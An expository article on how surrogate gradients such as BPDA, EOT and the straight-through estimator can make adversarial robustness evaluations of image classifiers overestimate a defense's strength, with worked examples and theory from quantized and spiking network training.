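# When surrogate gradients mislead robustness evaluations

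## How robustness evaluations come to depend on approximate gradients

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Usually the input is a photograph. The attacker changes its pixels by amounts a person can barely notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Researchers have known of this weakness in deep networks since 2013 and have proposed many defenses. Some clean up the image before classifying it, some add randomness, and some train the network on attacked images.

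An evaluator tests a defense by attacking it, and the strongest attacks generally rely on a gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the model's loss (its measure of error) rises as each pixel gets brighter. Many defenses contain a step that makes this gradient undefined, zero almost everywhere, or different each time the model runs. The evaluator then has to use a replacement, called a surrogate gradient. If the surrogate is poor, the attack fails and the defense scores well even if it is weak.

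### The perturbation limit and one step of PGD

Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, posed the attacker's task as a maximization over a set $S$ of permitted perturbations:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

For images, $S$ is usually an $\ell_\infty$ ball, meaning that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, $\epsilon$ is often 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

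Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to attempt this maximization. (Despite the name, it climbs the loss.) It starts from a random point inside the ball and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, the sign function keeps only "up" or "down" for each pixel, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ clips the result back into the permitted set. If a pixel has brightness 100 and can change by at most 8, and the loss keeps rising as the pixel darkens, a search that starts at 100 with a step size of 2 moves it to 98, 96, 94 and 92, where clipping stops it. If the gradient for that pixel is exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the pixel never moves.

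Experiments gave researchers decent reason to trust PGD. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would do much better. But they used the network's exact gradient, so their results don't carry over to PGD with a surrogate gradient.

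### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 images and the model still classifies 600 of them correctly, for a robust accuracy of 60%. Anyone can confirm the 400 errors by running the model on the altered images. But the evaluator knows only that this attack, at these settings, failed on the other 600. A better attack might succeed on some or all of them, so 60% is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack.

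Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that in ordinary testing the loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, whereas the loss under one particular attack can only underestimate the worst-case loss. They call the gap the model's "obscurity" to that attack. For one ImageNet defense, they put it at 75 percentage points or more, because the model scored 75% under the original evaluation and 0% under theirs.

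The designer of a defense has to show that no attack works, since a single working attack refutes it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this a "negative goal" in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and add that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable mistake in applying them. A mathematical proof would instead give a lower bound on robustness. In 2019, though, such proofs mostly required networks designed to make them possible, and Carlini and colleagues judged that the best unproven defenses often had far better estimated robustness. The evidence for most defenses was therefore a list of attacks that had failed.

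Running several attacks tightens the bound if the evaluator counts an image as broken whenever any of the attacks breaks it. If one attack breaks images 1 to 30 out of a hundred and another breaks images 21 to 50, each alone leaves 70% accuracy, but together they leave 50%. But adding more attacks helps very little if they all follow a bad gradient.

### Obfuscated gradients and the stand-ins for them

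*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the now common term "obfuscated gradients" for gradients that a defense's design makes missing, wrong, random or numerically unusable, so that following them fails to raise the loss. The older and broader term, "gradient masking", also covers networks whose gradients become unhelpful during training. The paper distinguished three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

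*Shattered* gradients are nonexistent or incorrect because the defense contains an operation that has no derivative or is numerically unstable. *Stochastic* gradients come from randomness at test time, which makes a single run a misleading estimate of the model's average behavior. *Vanishing or exploding* gradients arise when a defense runs a long loop of computation before classifying, for instance by repeatedly adjusting the image. Differentiating through the loop is like differentiating through an extremely deep network, so the gradients shrink towards zero or become extremely large. The paper proposed BPDA for shattered gradients, EOT for stochastic gradients, and a change of variables for vanishing or exploding gradients. A defense can have more than one of these problems and need a combination of techniques.

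**BPDA**, or backward pass differentiable approximation, deals with shattered gradients. Suppose the defended model is $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is a preprocessing step that nobody can usefully differentiate and $f$ is an ordinary network. The evaluator picks a smooth function $h$ that roughly matches $g$. The image goes forward through the real $g$, and only on the way back, when computing the gradient, does $h$ take its place:

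$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; J_h(x)^{\top}\, \nabla f\big|_{g(x)}$$

where $J_h$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$. Keeping the real component in the forward direction matters a good deal. When Athalye and colleagues substituted the smooth function in both directions, the attack became many times weaker against one defense and useless against another. They also warn that BPDA often needs more iterations than an exact gradient would, since each individual step is slightly off.

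**The straight-through estimator** is the simplest case. Some defenses round each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. Rounding is a step function, flat everywhere except at the jumps, so its derivative is zero or undefined and PGD has no useful gradient to follow. The straight-through estimator replaces the step function's derivative with that of a simpler function, often the identity $h(x)=x$, whose derivative is 1. With the identity, the evaluator only has to compute the network's gradient at the preprocessed image and apply it to the original. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes an attack library in which this takes one line of code. That convenience probably helps explain why the identity is so common, even for components it approximates badly.

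**EOT**, expectation over transformation, handles randomness by averaging. If the defense applies a random transformation $t$ before classifying, the attack should raise the loss averaged over all the transformations that might occur. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the evaluator draws $n$ transformations and computes

$$\nabla_x \,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x),y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(t_i(x),y)$$

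afresh at every step of PGD, with $L$ now standing for the loss of the classifier after the transformation. The averaging has to happen inside the attack. Running $n$ separate attacks against single draws and then averaging the resulting images is a different and much weaker procedure.

The change of variables, or reparameterization, is used against defenses with long loops. The evaluator looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and searches over $z$ instead of over pixels. The calculation then no longer has to include the loop. Such a function isn't always available, and the condition may hold only approximately in the defense as built. Athalye and colleagues also used BPDA against some loops.

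**Gradient-free attacks** give up on differentiating the model and use only its outputs. Some need the scores for each class, others only the final label. Uesato and colleagues used a score-based method called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which nudges all the pixels at once in a random pattern $v$ of plus and minus ones, then in the opposite pattern, and compares the two losses:

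$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + c\,v_i) - L(x - c\,v_i)}{2c}\; v_i$$

The nudge $c$ has a finite size, so the estimate can detect a jump in the loss that a derivative misses, because a derivative describes only an infinitely small neighbourhood. Attacks of this family need many queries, and Carlini and colleagues say that more than 100,000 is not unusual.

An evaluator can also use a transfer attack, computing adversarial inputs on a different model and applying them to the defended one. This avoids the defense's gradients, but success depends on how similar the two models are.

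### The 2018 survey and the problem it left behind

To find out how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness, without a formal proof, against an attacker who knows everything about the model except the random numbers it will draw. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Using the techniques above, the researchers circumvented six of the seven completely and one partially while staying within each paper's perturbation limit. They could not lower the claimed accuracy of the other two defenses, which trained the network on adversarial examples. Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions the same year with gradient-free attacks, so the finding is unlikely to be an artifact of BPDA or EOT.

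An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense with full knowledge of how that defense works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defense papers that tried one rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then selected thirteen recent defenses and circumvented them all without needing a new technique.

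Some of those thirteen evaluations had already used BPDA or EOT. This is the second-order problem, and the subject of everything that follows. The field had found out that bad gradients make a defense look strong, and had adopted tools to repair them, but a repair tool rests on assumptions of its own. BPDA assumes that the replacement resembles the real component closely enough, EOT that the number of samples suffices, and a gradient-free estimate that the budget of queries does. When an assumption fails, the attack fails too, and the paper can now report that its defense withstood BPDA. (Surrogate gradients don't explain all thirteen cases. One ensemble of networks fell from 48% accuracy to 10% once the evaluators used a larger step and more iterations.)

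A defense can be designed to violate BPDA's assumption that $g(x)$, the output of a preprocessing step, is close to its input $x$. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposes preprocessing steps whose random output differs a lot from their input. In its experiments, five of the six older preprocessing defenses fell below 5% accuracy after 50 rounds of BPDA, while the strongly randomized ones held up well. The paper attributes this to the large difference between $g(x)$ and $x$. That may be right, but it only explains why the identity is a poor replacement for $g$. There could still be just as many adversarial examples, and an evaluator with a better replacement $h$ might find them.

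More recent evaluations tend to use several attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses BPDA, attacks on two smooth surrogate models, and the gradient-free Square Attack, and reports the lowest accuracy any of them produces. This is better than relying on a single surrogate, but the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Three sources of error in an evaluation

A bad gradient is one of several reasons why a robustness figure can be too high. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) splits the gap between true and measured robustness into three parts, each caused by a compromise that makes the calculation feasible.

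One approximation is the set of permitted inputs. People care about every image that looks the same to a human, but no one can write that set down, so evaluators use a ball of radius $\epsilon$. A model may be perfectly robust inside the ball and still fail on a slightly rotated picture.

The loss is another source of approximation. The attacker wants a wrong label, but whether the label is wrong changes only in jumps and so gives no useful gradient. PGD therefore maximizes a smooth substitute, typically cross-entropy, which grows as the model's probability for the correct class falls. The point with the highest loss may still be classified correctly, even when an adversarial example exists nearby. Xia and colleagues give a toy classifier with two inputs and three classes, whose scores are $0.2x_0+0.8x_1$, $0.9x_0+0.4x_1$ and $0.3x_0+0.9x_1$. Suppose the point $(-0.5,\,0.45)$ is correctly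 assigned to the first class, and each coordinate can move by up to 0.1. The cross-entropy is highest at $(-0.4,\,0.35)$, where it reaches 0.975 and the label is still correct. At $(-0.4,\,0.55)$ the label is wrong, yet the loss is only 0.964. Even a perfect search for the highest loss would miss this adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent and found the fault in several published evaluations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise treats it as known that attacks on a surrogate loss overestimate robustness.

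The last part comes from the search method. Even with the right set and a sound loss, nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, and PGD settles for whatever it reaches. Xia and colleagues place obfuscated gradients here, as the extreme case in which the search stops working. (The parts needn't all push the same way: in the toy example, a sloppy search might stumble on the adversarial point that a perfect one misses.)

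Surrogate gradients belong mainly to this last part. Unlike a surrogate loss, which changes the attack's objective, a surrogate gradient changes only the direction of each step towards it. Too few iterations, a badly chosen step size and unlucky starting points are search errors as well, so a failed attack doesn't by itself show that the surrogate is at fault. Using exact gradients doesn't guarantee an accurate evaluation either. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that gradient-based attacks in general still overestimate robustness, which is one reason why AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of several attacks, has become the de facto standard for benchmarking.

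In practice, the errors also occur together. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defense that rejects an image if the model's scores shift suspiciously under random noise. Its designers had attacked it with PGD and EOT, with little success. EOT's averaging handled the noise, but the loss still pushed the model towards abnormally high confidence, which the detector also picked up. Tramèr and colleagues instead used EOT to match the scores of an ordinary image from another class, and fooled the classifier every time without being detected.

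## When a surrogate gradient points in a useful direction

An attack can succeed without the exact gradient if it has a direction that raises the loss, and many directions do. A short calculation shows which ones, and why the straight-through estimator works well on some components but leads the attack to lower the loss on others.

### The condition for progress

Let $F(x)$ be the loss that the attacker wants to raise, $\nabla F$ its exact gradient and $s$ the surrogate. Suppose that $\nabla F$ is $\beta$-Lipschitz, meaning that between any two images it changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance between them. A small $\beta$ therefore means a gently curved loss. For a step of size $\eta$ along $s$,

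$$F(x+\eta s) \;\ge\; F(x) + \eta\,\langle \nabla F(x),\, s\rangle - \frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\,\|s\|^2$$

The inner product $\langle \nabla F, s\rangle$ multiplies $\nabla F$ and $s$ pixel by pixel and sums the results. If the loss were linear, the step would increase it by $\eta\langle \nabla F, s\rangle$. The last term is the largest amount by which curvature can reduce that increase.

If the inner product $\langle \nabla F, s\rangle$ is positive, meaning that the surrogate $s$ lies within 90 degrees of the exact gradient, any positive step size $\eta$ below $2\langle \nabla F, s\rangle / (\beta\|s\|^2)$ is certain to raise the loss. When the surrogate is long and the inner product is small, this guarantee covers only tiny steps.

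With the best step size, the guaranteed gain is $\|\nabla F\|^2\cos^2\varphi\,/\,(2\beta)$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the surrogate and the exact gradient. A surrogate 60 degrees off still guarantees a quarter of the exact gradient's gain, and one 84 degrees off guarantees about 1%. A mediocre surrogate therefore tends to slow an attack rather than stop it, which is why BPDA often needs extra iterations.

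Athalye and colleagues consider the straight-through estimator useful enough when averaged over many steps. That is reasonable if the estimator's errors differ from step to step and partly cancel, but averaging does not reduce an error that is the same at every step.

PGD usually keeps just the sign of each entry, so the length of $s$ drops out. The gain, ignoring curvature, becomes

$$\eta \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\mathrm{sign}(s_i)$$

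Each pixel with the right sign adds the size of its gradient entry, and each pixel with the wrong sign subtracts it. Errors on the large entries matter most, so the share of matching signs is a poor measure of a surrogate's quality. Suppose the exact gradient is $(10, 1, 1, 1, 1)$. A surrogate that gets only the first sign wrong matches four signs out of five but lowers the loss, since $-10+4=-6$, while one that gets only the first sign right matches one out of five but raises it.

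A positive inner product doesn't guarantee that a sign step raises the loss either. With a gradient of $(1,1,1)$ and a surrogate of $(3,-1,-1)$, the inner product is $1$, but the sign step brightens one pixel and darkens two equally important ones, so the loss falls.

### The identity surrogate on components that mix or move pixels

Take a defended model $f(g(x))$ whose preprocessing step $g$ happens to be differentiable, so that there is an exact gradient to compare with. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of $g$, the matrix of its derivatives, and let $v$ be the gradient of the loss at the preprocessed image. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is $J^\top v$. The identity surrogate leaves out $J$ and returns $v$. Their inner product is

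$$\langle J^\top v,\, v\rangle = v^\top J v$$

Some preprocessing steps are orthogonal projections, such as replacing every pixel in a block with the block's average. The Jacobian $P$ then satisfies $P = P^\top = P^2$, so the inner product is $v^\top P v = \|Pv\|^2$, which is never negative. For a block of two pixels and $v=(3,1)$, the exact gradient is $(2,2)$ and the inner product is 8.

Even when a surrogate gradient points in a useful direction, a sign step can lower the loss. In a block of three pixels with $v=(4,-1,-1)$, the exact gradient is $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$, so brightening any of the pixels raises the loss. A step along the signs of $v$ brightens one pixel and darkens two by the same amount, which lowers the average brightness and therefore the loss.

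The identity does much worse on a component that moves pixels. Let $g$ shift four pixels in a circle by one place, so that $(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)$ becomes $(x_4,x_1,x_2,x_3)$, and let $v=(1,-1,1,-1)$. The exact gradient is $v$ moved back by one place, which is $(-1,1,-1,1)$. Its inner product with $v$ is $-4$, so the surrogate points in exactly the opposite direction and every step lowers the loss as fast as possible. With $v=(1,1,-1,-1)$ the inner product would be 0, and with four equal entries the surrogate would equal the exact gradient. The harm from a shift depends on how quickly $v$ varies from one pixel to the next.

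Carlini and colleagues suggest the identity for a denoising step whose output is close to its input. This condition compares outputs, though, whereas a gradient depends on how the output changes. On a uniformly grey image, the circular shift returns exactly what it received, and the identity can still point the wrong way. A condition on derivatives is safer. If the matrix $J-I$ never stretches a vector by more than a factor $\kappa$, then

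$$v^\top J v \;\ge\; (1-\kappa)\,\|v\|^2$$

and the inner product is positive for every nonzero $v$ as long as $\kappa<1$.

A shift is easy to differentiate, so it doesn't need a surrogate. Problems arise when a defense combines a geometric change with an operation like rounding, and the evaluator uses the identity as the surrogate for the whole combination. It would be better to differentiate the geometric change exactly and use the identity only for the rounding.

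### A reference direction for staircase functions

The comparison above relied on an exact gradient. The gradient of a staircase function such as rounding is zero or undefined everywhere, so its inner product with any surrogate is too. We therefore need to define a useful direction before we can judge whether a surrogate points in one.

One way to judge a surrogate gradient is to check how the permitted changes affect the defense's output. Suppose a defense rounds each pixel to one of 16 levels: 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255. A pixel with brightness 100 becomes 102. If the attacker can change it by at most 8, raising it to 108 still gives 102, but lowering it to 93 gives 85. Now suppose the surrogate treats the rounding as the identity. If the network's gradient points towards a brighter pixel, the attack raises the pixel, which has no effect. If it points towards a darker one, the attack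 moves the pixel the right way, but the drop from 102 to 85 is so large that the network's gradient at 102 may be a bad guide to the loss at 85.

The other option is the smoothed loss, the loss averaged over small random changes to the input:

$$F_r(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[F(x + r u)\big]$$

where $u$ is random noise and $r$ sets its width. Averaging turns each jump into a ramp, and a ramp has a slope.

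For example, suppose we add noise drawn uniformly from between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ to a value before rounding it to a whole number. The value 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise, so its average after rounding is 2.3. The same holds for any other value, so the averaged rounding function is the identity, and its derivative is 1. If whatever follows the rounding is linear, the straight-through estimator is therefore the exact gradient of the smoothed loss. When an ordinary network follows, the estimator is only an approximation, because the average of the network's outputs isn't its output for the average input.

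The smoothed slope depends heavily on the width of the noise. Suppose the nearest jump is two brightness levels away and has a height of 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, the slope is practically zero because the noise almost never reaches the jump. With a standard deviation of 2, the slope is about 0.12, and with 20 it falls to 0.02. Very wide noise also blurs unrelated jumps together.

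For Gaussian noise, the gradient of the smoothed loss is $\mathbb{E}_u[F(x+ru)\,u]/r$. Like SPSA, this formula needs only values of the loss and so copes with jumps, but the estimate is noisy unless the evaluator draws many samples. Raising the smoothed loss is a sensible aim for an attacker. If the average over a neighbourhood exceeds some value, then at least one point in it does too. (That point may lie outside the permitted set, so the attacker still has to check.)

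### Why smoothing justifies one layer but not several

Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, related surrogates to smoothing in spiking networks, whose units communicate by all-or-nothing pulses. They began with a single unit that outputs 1 if its input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A common surrogate replaces the derivative of this step with that of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. They compared this unit with a noisy one that fires with a probability given by the same sigmoid. The noisy unit's average output is the sigmoid, so the derivative of that average equals the surrogate derivative. For one unit, then, a surrogate is the true derivative of a smoothed output, as long as its steepness matches the noise.

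The equality doesn't hold with several layers. The chain rule multiplies the layers' derivatives, and the average of a product isn't the product of the averages unless the factors are independent. These derivatives aren't independent, because each layer depends on the one before it.

Gygax and Zenke found a partial justification for surrogate gradients in stochastic automatic differentiation, a method for differentiating programs that make random discrete choices. It runs the noisy network once, keeps the resulting pattern of pulses fixed, and smooths each unit given the previous layer's output. This leads to the same formulas as surrogate gradients but introduces some bias. A network without noise has only one possible pattern, and the steepness of the surrogate becomes a free choice because the "correct" steepness would be infinite.

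They also showed, with a network of just four units, that a surrogate can have the wrong sign. The units are steep sigmoids, so an exact derivative exists. The signal passes through one unit and then splits into two branches with weights 0.05 and 0.1, which enter the output with opposite signs. The real units have a steepness of 100, and the surrogate uses a steepness of 25. The sign of the derivative with respect to the first weight depends on which branch contributes more. Putting their values into the formula gives

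$$0.05 \times 0.070 - 0.1 \times 0.0066 \approx +0.003$$

for the real network and

$$0.05 \times 0.227 - 0.1 \times 0.173 \approx -0.006$$

for the surrogate. The second branch has the larger weight, but its unit is close to saturation, where the real curve is almost flat, so it has hardly any influence on the output. The gentler surrogate curve gives it that influence back. The same difference between branches appears in the derivative with respect to the input. If the first weight is slightly above zero, an attack on this network would step the wrong way too.

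Another of their experiments tested whether surrogate gradients might be the exact gradients of some other, unstated loss. They integrated the surrogate gradient around a circle in weight space. The total must be zero for the gradient of any function, because the function has the same value at the start and end of the circle. Their total wasn't zero, and taking finer steps didn't remove the discrepancy. An attacker who follows a surrogate through several layers is therefore not, in general, following the gradient of any loss, and the search may not converge.

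### A network for which the surrogate provably works

Theorists have nevertheless proved that surrogates work for some small networks. In *Blended Coarse Gradient Descent for Full Quantization of Deep Neural Networks*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "coarse gradient" for what the chain rule returns when a surrogate replaces the derivative of a staircase function. They also found that, although the derivative with respect to an activation function's step size is exact almost everywhere, their networks trained better with a cruder approximation of it.

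Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, asked why following the coarse gradient should lower a network's loss at all. In their model, an input $Z$ consists of $m$ patches $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$, each a list of $n$ numbers. A shared weight vector $w$ scores each patch, a binary activation turns the score into 1 if it is positive and 0 if not, and a second layer with weights $a$ adds up the results:

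$$y(Z) = \sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\mathbf{1}\{Z_i^\top w > 0\}$$

The correct answers come from a network of the same form with unknown weights $w^*$ and $a^*$, where $w^*$ has length 1. The loss is half the squared difference between the two outputs. Every number in $Z$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution.

The loss for any single input is a step function of $w$, but the average loss $\bar L$ over all possible inputs is smooth. This is because $w$ and $w^*$ disagree about a random patch with probability $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, and this probability changes gradually as $w$ turns. The true gradient of $\bar L$ serves as the reference direction. This gradient isn't available in a real training run, which must use a surrogate.

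The researchers compared three surrogates for the binary step. The identity has a derivative of 1 everywhere. The ReLU, a function that returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, has a derivative of 1 for positive inputs only. The clipped ReLU also levels off at 1, so its derivative is 1 only for inputs between 0 and 1. For the ReLU, the inner product of the expected coarse gradient with the true one is

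$$\Big\langle \mathbb{E}_Z[s_{\text{relu}}],\ \frac{\partial \bar L}{\partial w}\Big\rangle = \frac{\sin\theta}{2(\sqrt{2\pi})^3\,\|w\|}\,(a^\top a^*)^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

With the ReLU as the surrogate, the inner product between the average surrogate gradient and the true gradient is never negative, so on average the surrogate never points against the true gradient. The clipped ReLU has a similar property. For the identity, the inner product is exactly twice as large as for the ReLU, so the inner product alone gives no reason to avoid the identity.

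The identity fails because of its length, the other quantity in the progress condition. For the ReLU and the clipped ReLU, Yin and colleagues proved a bound of the form

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}_Z[s]\big\|^2 \le A\left(\Big\|\frac{\partial \bar L}{\partial a}\Big\|^2 + \Big\langle \mathbb{E}_Z[s],\ \frac{\partial \bar L}{\partial w}\Big\rangle\right)$$

for a constant $A$, as long as $a$ stays bounded and $w$ doesn't shrink to zero. When there is little left to gain, the surrogate is short as well, and one small learning rate is safe throughout. The average loss then falls at every step, and training converges to a minimum or a saddle point (a point where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some direction).

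No such constant exists for the identity, because its expected coarse gradient isn't zero at certain local minima where $w$ points directly away from $w^*$. With two patches and $a^*=(1,0)$, for instance, one such minimum has $a=(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$. The formulas give the identity's expected coarse gradient a length of about 0.09 there, while the ReLU's is exactly zero. As training approaches such a point, the inner product shrinks towards zero but the length of the identity's expected coarse gradient doesn't. The safe step size therefore shrinks to zero, so any fixed learning rate eventually raises the loss.

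These minima are poor solutions, so being pushed away from them might help. To see what happens in larger networks, Yin and colleagues trained image classifiers whose activations could take only a few values. The validation accuracies below are percentages.

| Network and data | Activation bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST digits | 4 | 98.98 | 99.32 | 99.24 |
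| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 90.19 | 92.01 | 92.08 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 54.16 | 86.59 | 91.24 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 46.52 | 48.05 | 88.39 |

The choice of surrogate gradient hardly matters on the small LeNet-5, but it makes a difference of 37 percentage points on ResNet-20 with 4-bit activations. The ReLU surrogate provably works well in the two-layer model but collapses on ResNet-20 with 2-bit activations.

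Even when training started from a good solution, the identity drove it away. The researchers took the weights that the ReLU and the clipped ReLU had found for the 4-bit ResNet-20 and continued training with the identity at a tiny learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The training loss and the validation error both rose significantly within 20 epochs (passes through the data), and a further 200 epochs at normal learning rates ended in a much worse solution. The theorem does not predict this, because in the two-layer model the identity's expected coarse gradient vanishes at the correct answer.

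### When the choice of surrogate hardly matters

*Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to contradict these results. It considers networks that round their weights rather than their activations. Researchers had proposed many elaborate surrogates for this rounding, on the theory that a closer match to the staircase gives better gradients. Schoenbauer and colleagues proved that the plain identity can replace any surrogate whose derivative is positive, bounded and changes gradually. If the learning rate is small, a network using the identity trains in nearly the same way as one using the surrogate, once the learning rate is rescaled and the starting weights are adjusted. With Adam, an optimizer that normalizes its step sizes, these adjustments are unnecessary.

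Their experiments support this fairly well. On a small MNIST network with 2-bit weights, 98.31% of the rounded weights ended up the same under both surrogates, compared with 98.66% when they kept the surrogate and raised the learning rate by 1%. On ResNet50, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, the figures were 68.94% and 75.64%, so the equivalence is looser there. Validation accuracy still differed by only about one point, with the identity surrogate scoring higher.

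The two results are compatible because the surrogate enters the calculation at different points. When a network rounds its weights, the surrogate multiplies each weight's own gradient by a positive number, which changes how far the weight moves but not which way. If the network rounds its activations instead, the surrogate's factors enter in the middle of the chain rule, before the contributions of many units are summed, and can reverse the sign of the sum, as in Gygax and Zenke's four-unit network. Schoenbauer and colleagues explicitly excluded activation rounding from their analysis.

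When a defense only rounds each pixel separately, a surrogate with a positive derivative multiplies each pixel's gradient by a positive number, and PGD then keeps only the sign. Every such surrogate therefore produces exactly the same attack as the identity. An evaluator who wants a stronger attack has to change something else, such as the step size or the loss, or use a method that can detect jumps.

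### Finite data and the assumptions behind the proofs

The 2019 proof assumes unlimited training data. Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, dropped this assumption for a similar two-layer network whose weights are binary as well as its activations. If each patch has $n$ numbers, on the order of $n^2$ samples are enough to recover the correct weights from the average of the weights over the training run. On the order of $n^4$ samples guarantee that the current weights also exactly match the correct ones at some point in training, although roughly $n^2$ seemed to be enough in experiments. The proof works because, with enough samples, the coarse gradient is close to a fixed multiple of $w-w^*$, the difference between the current and correct weights, so following it downhill leads almost straight to the correct weights. The error in this approximation shrinks with the square root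 of the sample size.

The proof relies on Gaussian data, and the experiments suggest that this assumption matters. When Jeong and colleagues drew the data uniformly from between 0 and 1, or as random zeros and ones, the success rate stayed low no matter how many samples they used. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation improved it markedly. A binary network trained on MNIST stalled at about 30% training accuracy without this normalization and reached about 96% with it. So a surrogate can be adequate for one distribution of inputs and bad for another, even when it replaces the same component.

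Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, identified conditions under which the coarse gradient is a genuine (sub)gradient after all, though of a different loss from the network's own. The network has one layer of binary units with trainable weights, and output weights fixed at plus or minus the same number. If all the trainable weights start at zero, the identity surrogate gives every unit the same update up to its sign. The whole layer then stays proportional to a single vector $u$, and the predicted label for an input $x$ is just the sign of $u^\top x$. If the network is also wide enough and trained with the hinge loss, which penalizes answers that aren't correct by a set margin, training amounts to subgradient descent on

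$$\max(0,\,-y\,u^\top x)$$

where $y=\pm1$ is the correct label. (A subgradient extends the idea of a gradient to functions with kinks.) This is essentially the perceptron algorithm of the 1950s. Ying's result needs no Gaussian data and comes with a bound on how well the trained network does on new data. But it gets there by reducing the network to a linear classifier, so it offers little reassurance about networks that really need their hidden layer.

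### From training a network to attacking an input

These theorems all concern training, where the weights change and the loss is averaged over data. An attack changes a single input while the weights stay fixed. The derivatives come from the same chain rule, but many of the conditions the proofs rely on are missing in an attack.

The most obvious difference is that an attack does not average over inputs. The average loss of Yin and colleagues is smooth because it covers infinitely many inputs, but an attack has one image, and the loss as a function of that image is a staircase. Even in training, they found that with only a few samples, following the coarse gradient reduces the loss only on a coarse scale. An attacker can add noise to the image and average over the noisy copies, which leads back to the smoothed loss.

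A surrogate's record in training can also be a bad guide to its usefulness in attacks. Imagine a network with one input and two binary units. One unit switches on at $x=1$ and adds 1 to the output. The other has an input weight of 3, switches on at $x=3$ and subtracts 1:

$$f(x) = \mathbf{1}\{x-1>0\} - \mathbf{1}\{3(x-3)>0\}$$

The attacker starts at $x=0.9$, where the output is 0, and wants to raise it, which moving to 1.1 would do. The identity surrogate gives both units a derivative of 1 wherever the input is, so it returns $1-3=-2$. The attack moves left, away from the jump, and never raises the output. The clipped ReLU, the best surrogate in the ResNet-20 experiments, returns zero for both units because both are below their thresholds, so the attack doesn't move. During training, other inputs would have switched these units on and supplied a gradient. A sigmoid surrogate, which gives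 most weight to units near their thresholds, returns about $0.249 - 3\times 0.002 \approx 0.24$ and moves the attack right, toward the jump.

The identity is also an ideal surrogate for some networks. Differentiating Ying's network with respect to its input, with the identity in place of the binary step, gives exactly the vector $u$. The network predicts the sign of $u^\top x$, and $u$ is the direction that changes $u^\top x$ fastest. But this result depends on the special form that the weights take after training from zero.

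Jeong and colleagues also report that when some of the training labels were noisy, the weights kept reaching the correct values and leaving them again, because the surrogate gradient isn't zero there. An attack could plausibly do the same, reaching an adversarial example and then moving away from it, so an evaluator should check every image the attack produces, not just the last one.

A bad surrogate is also easier to notice in training than in an attack. If it ruins a training run, the network has 54% accuracy, and the person training it notices and tries something else. A ruined attack produces a high robust accuracy, which is what the designer of the defense was hoping for, so the designer has little reason to replace the surrogate and may even have a reason to keep it. The popularity of identity surrogates for training is therefore weak evidence that they are good enough for attacks.

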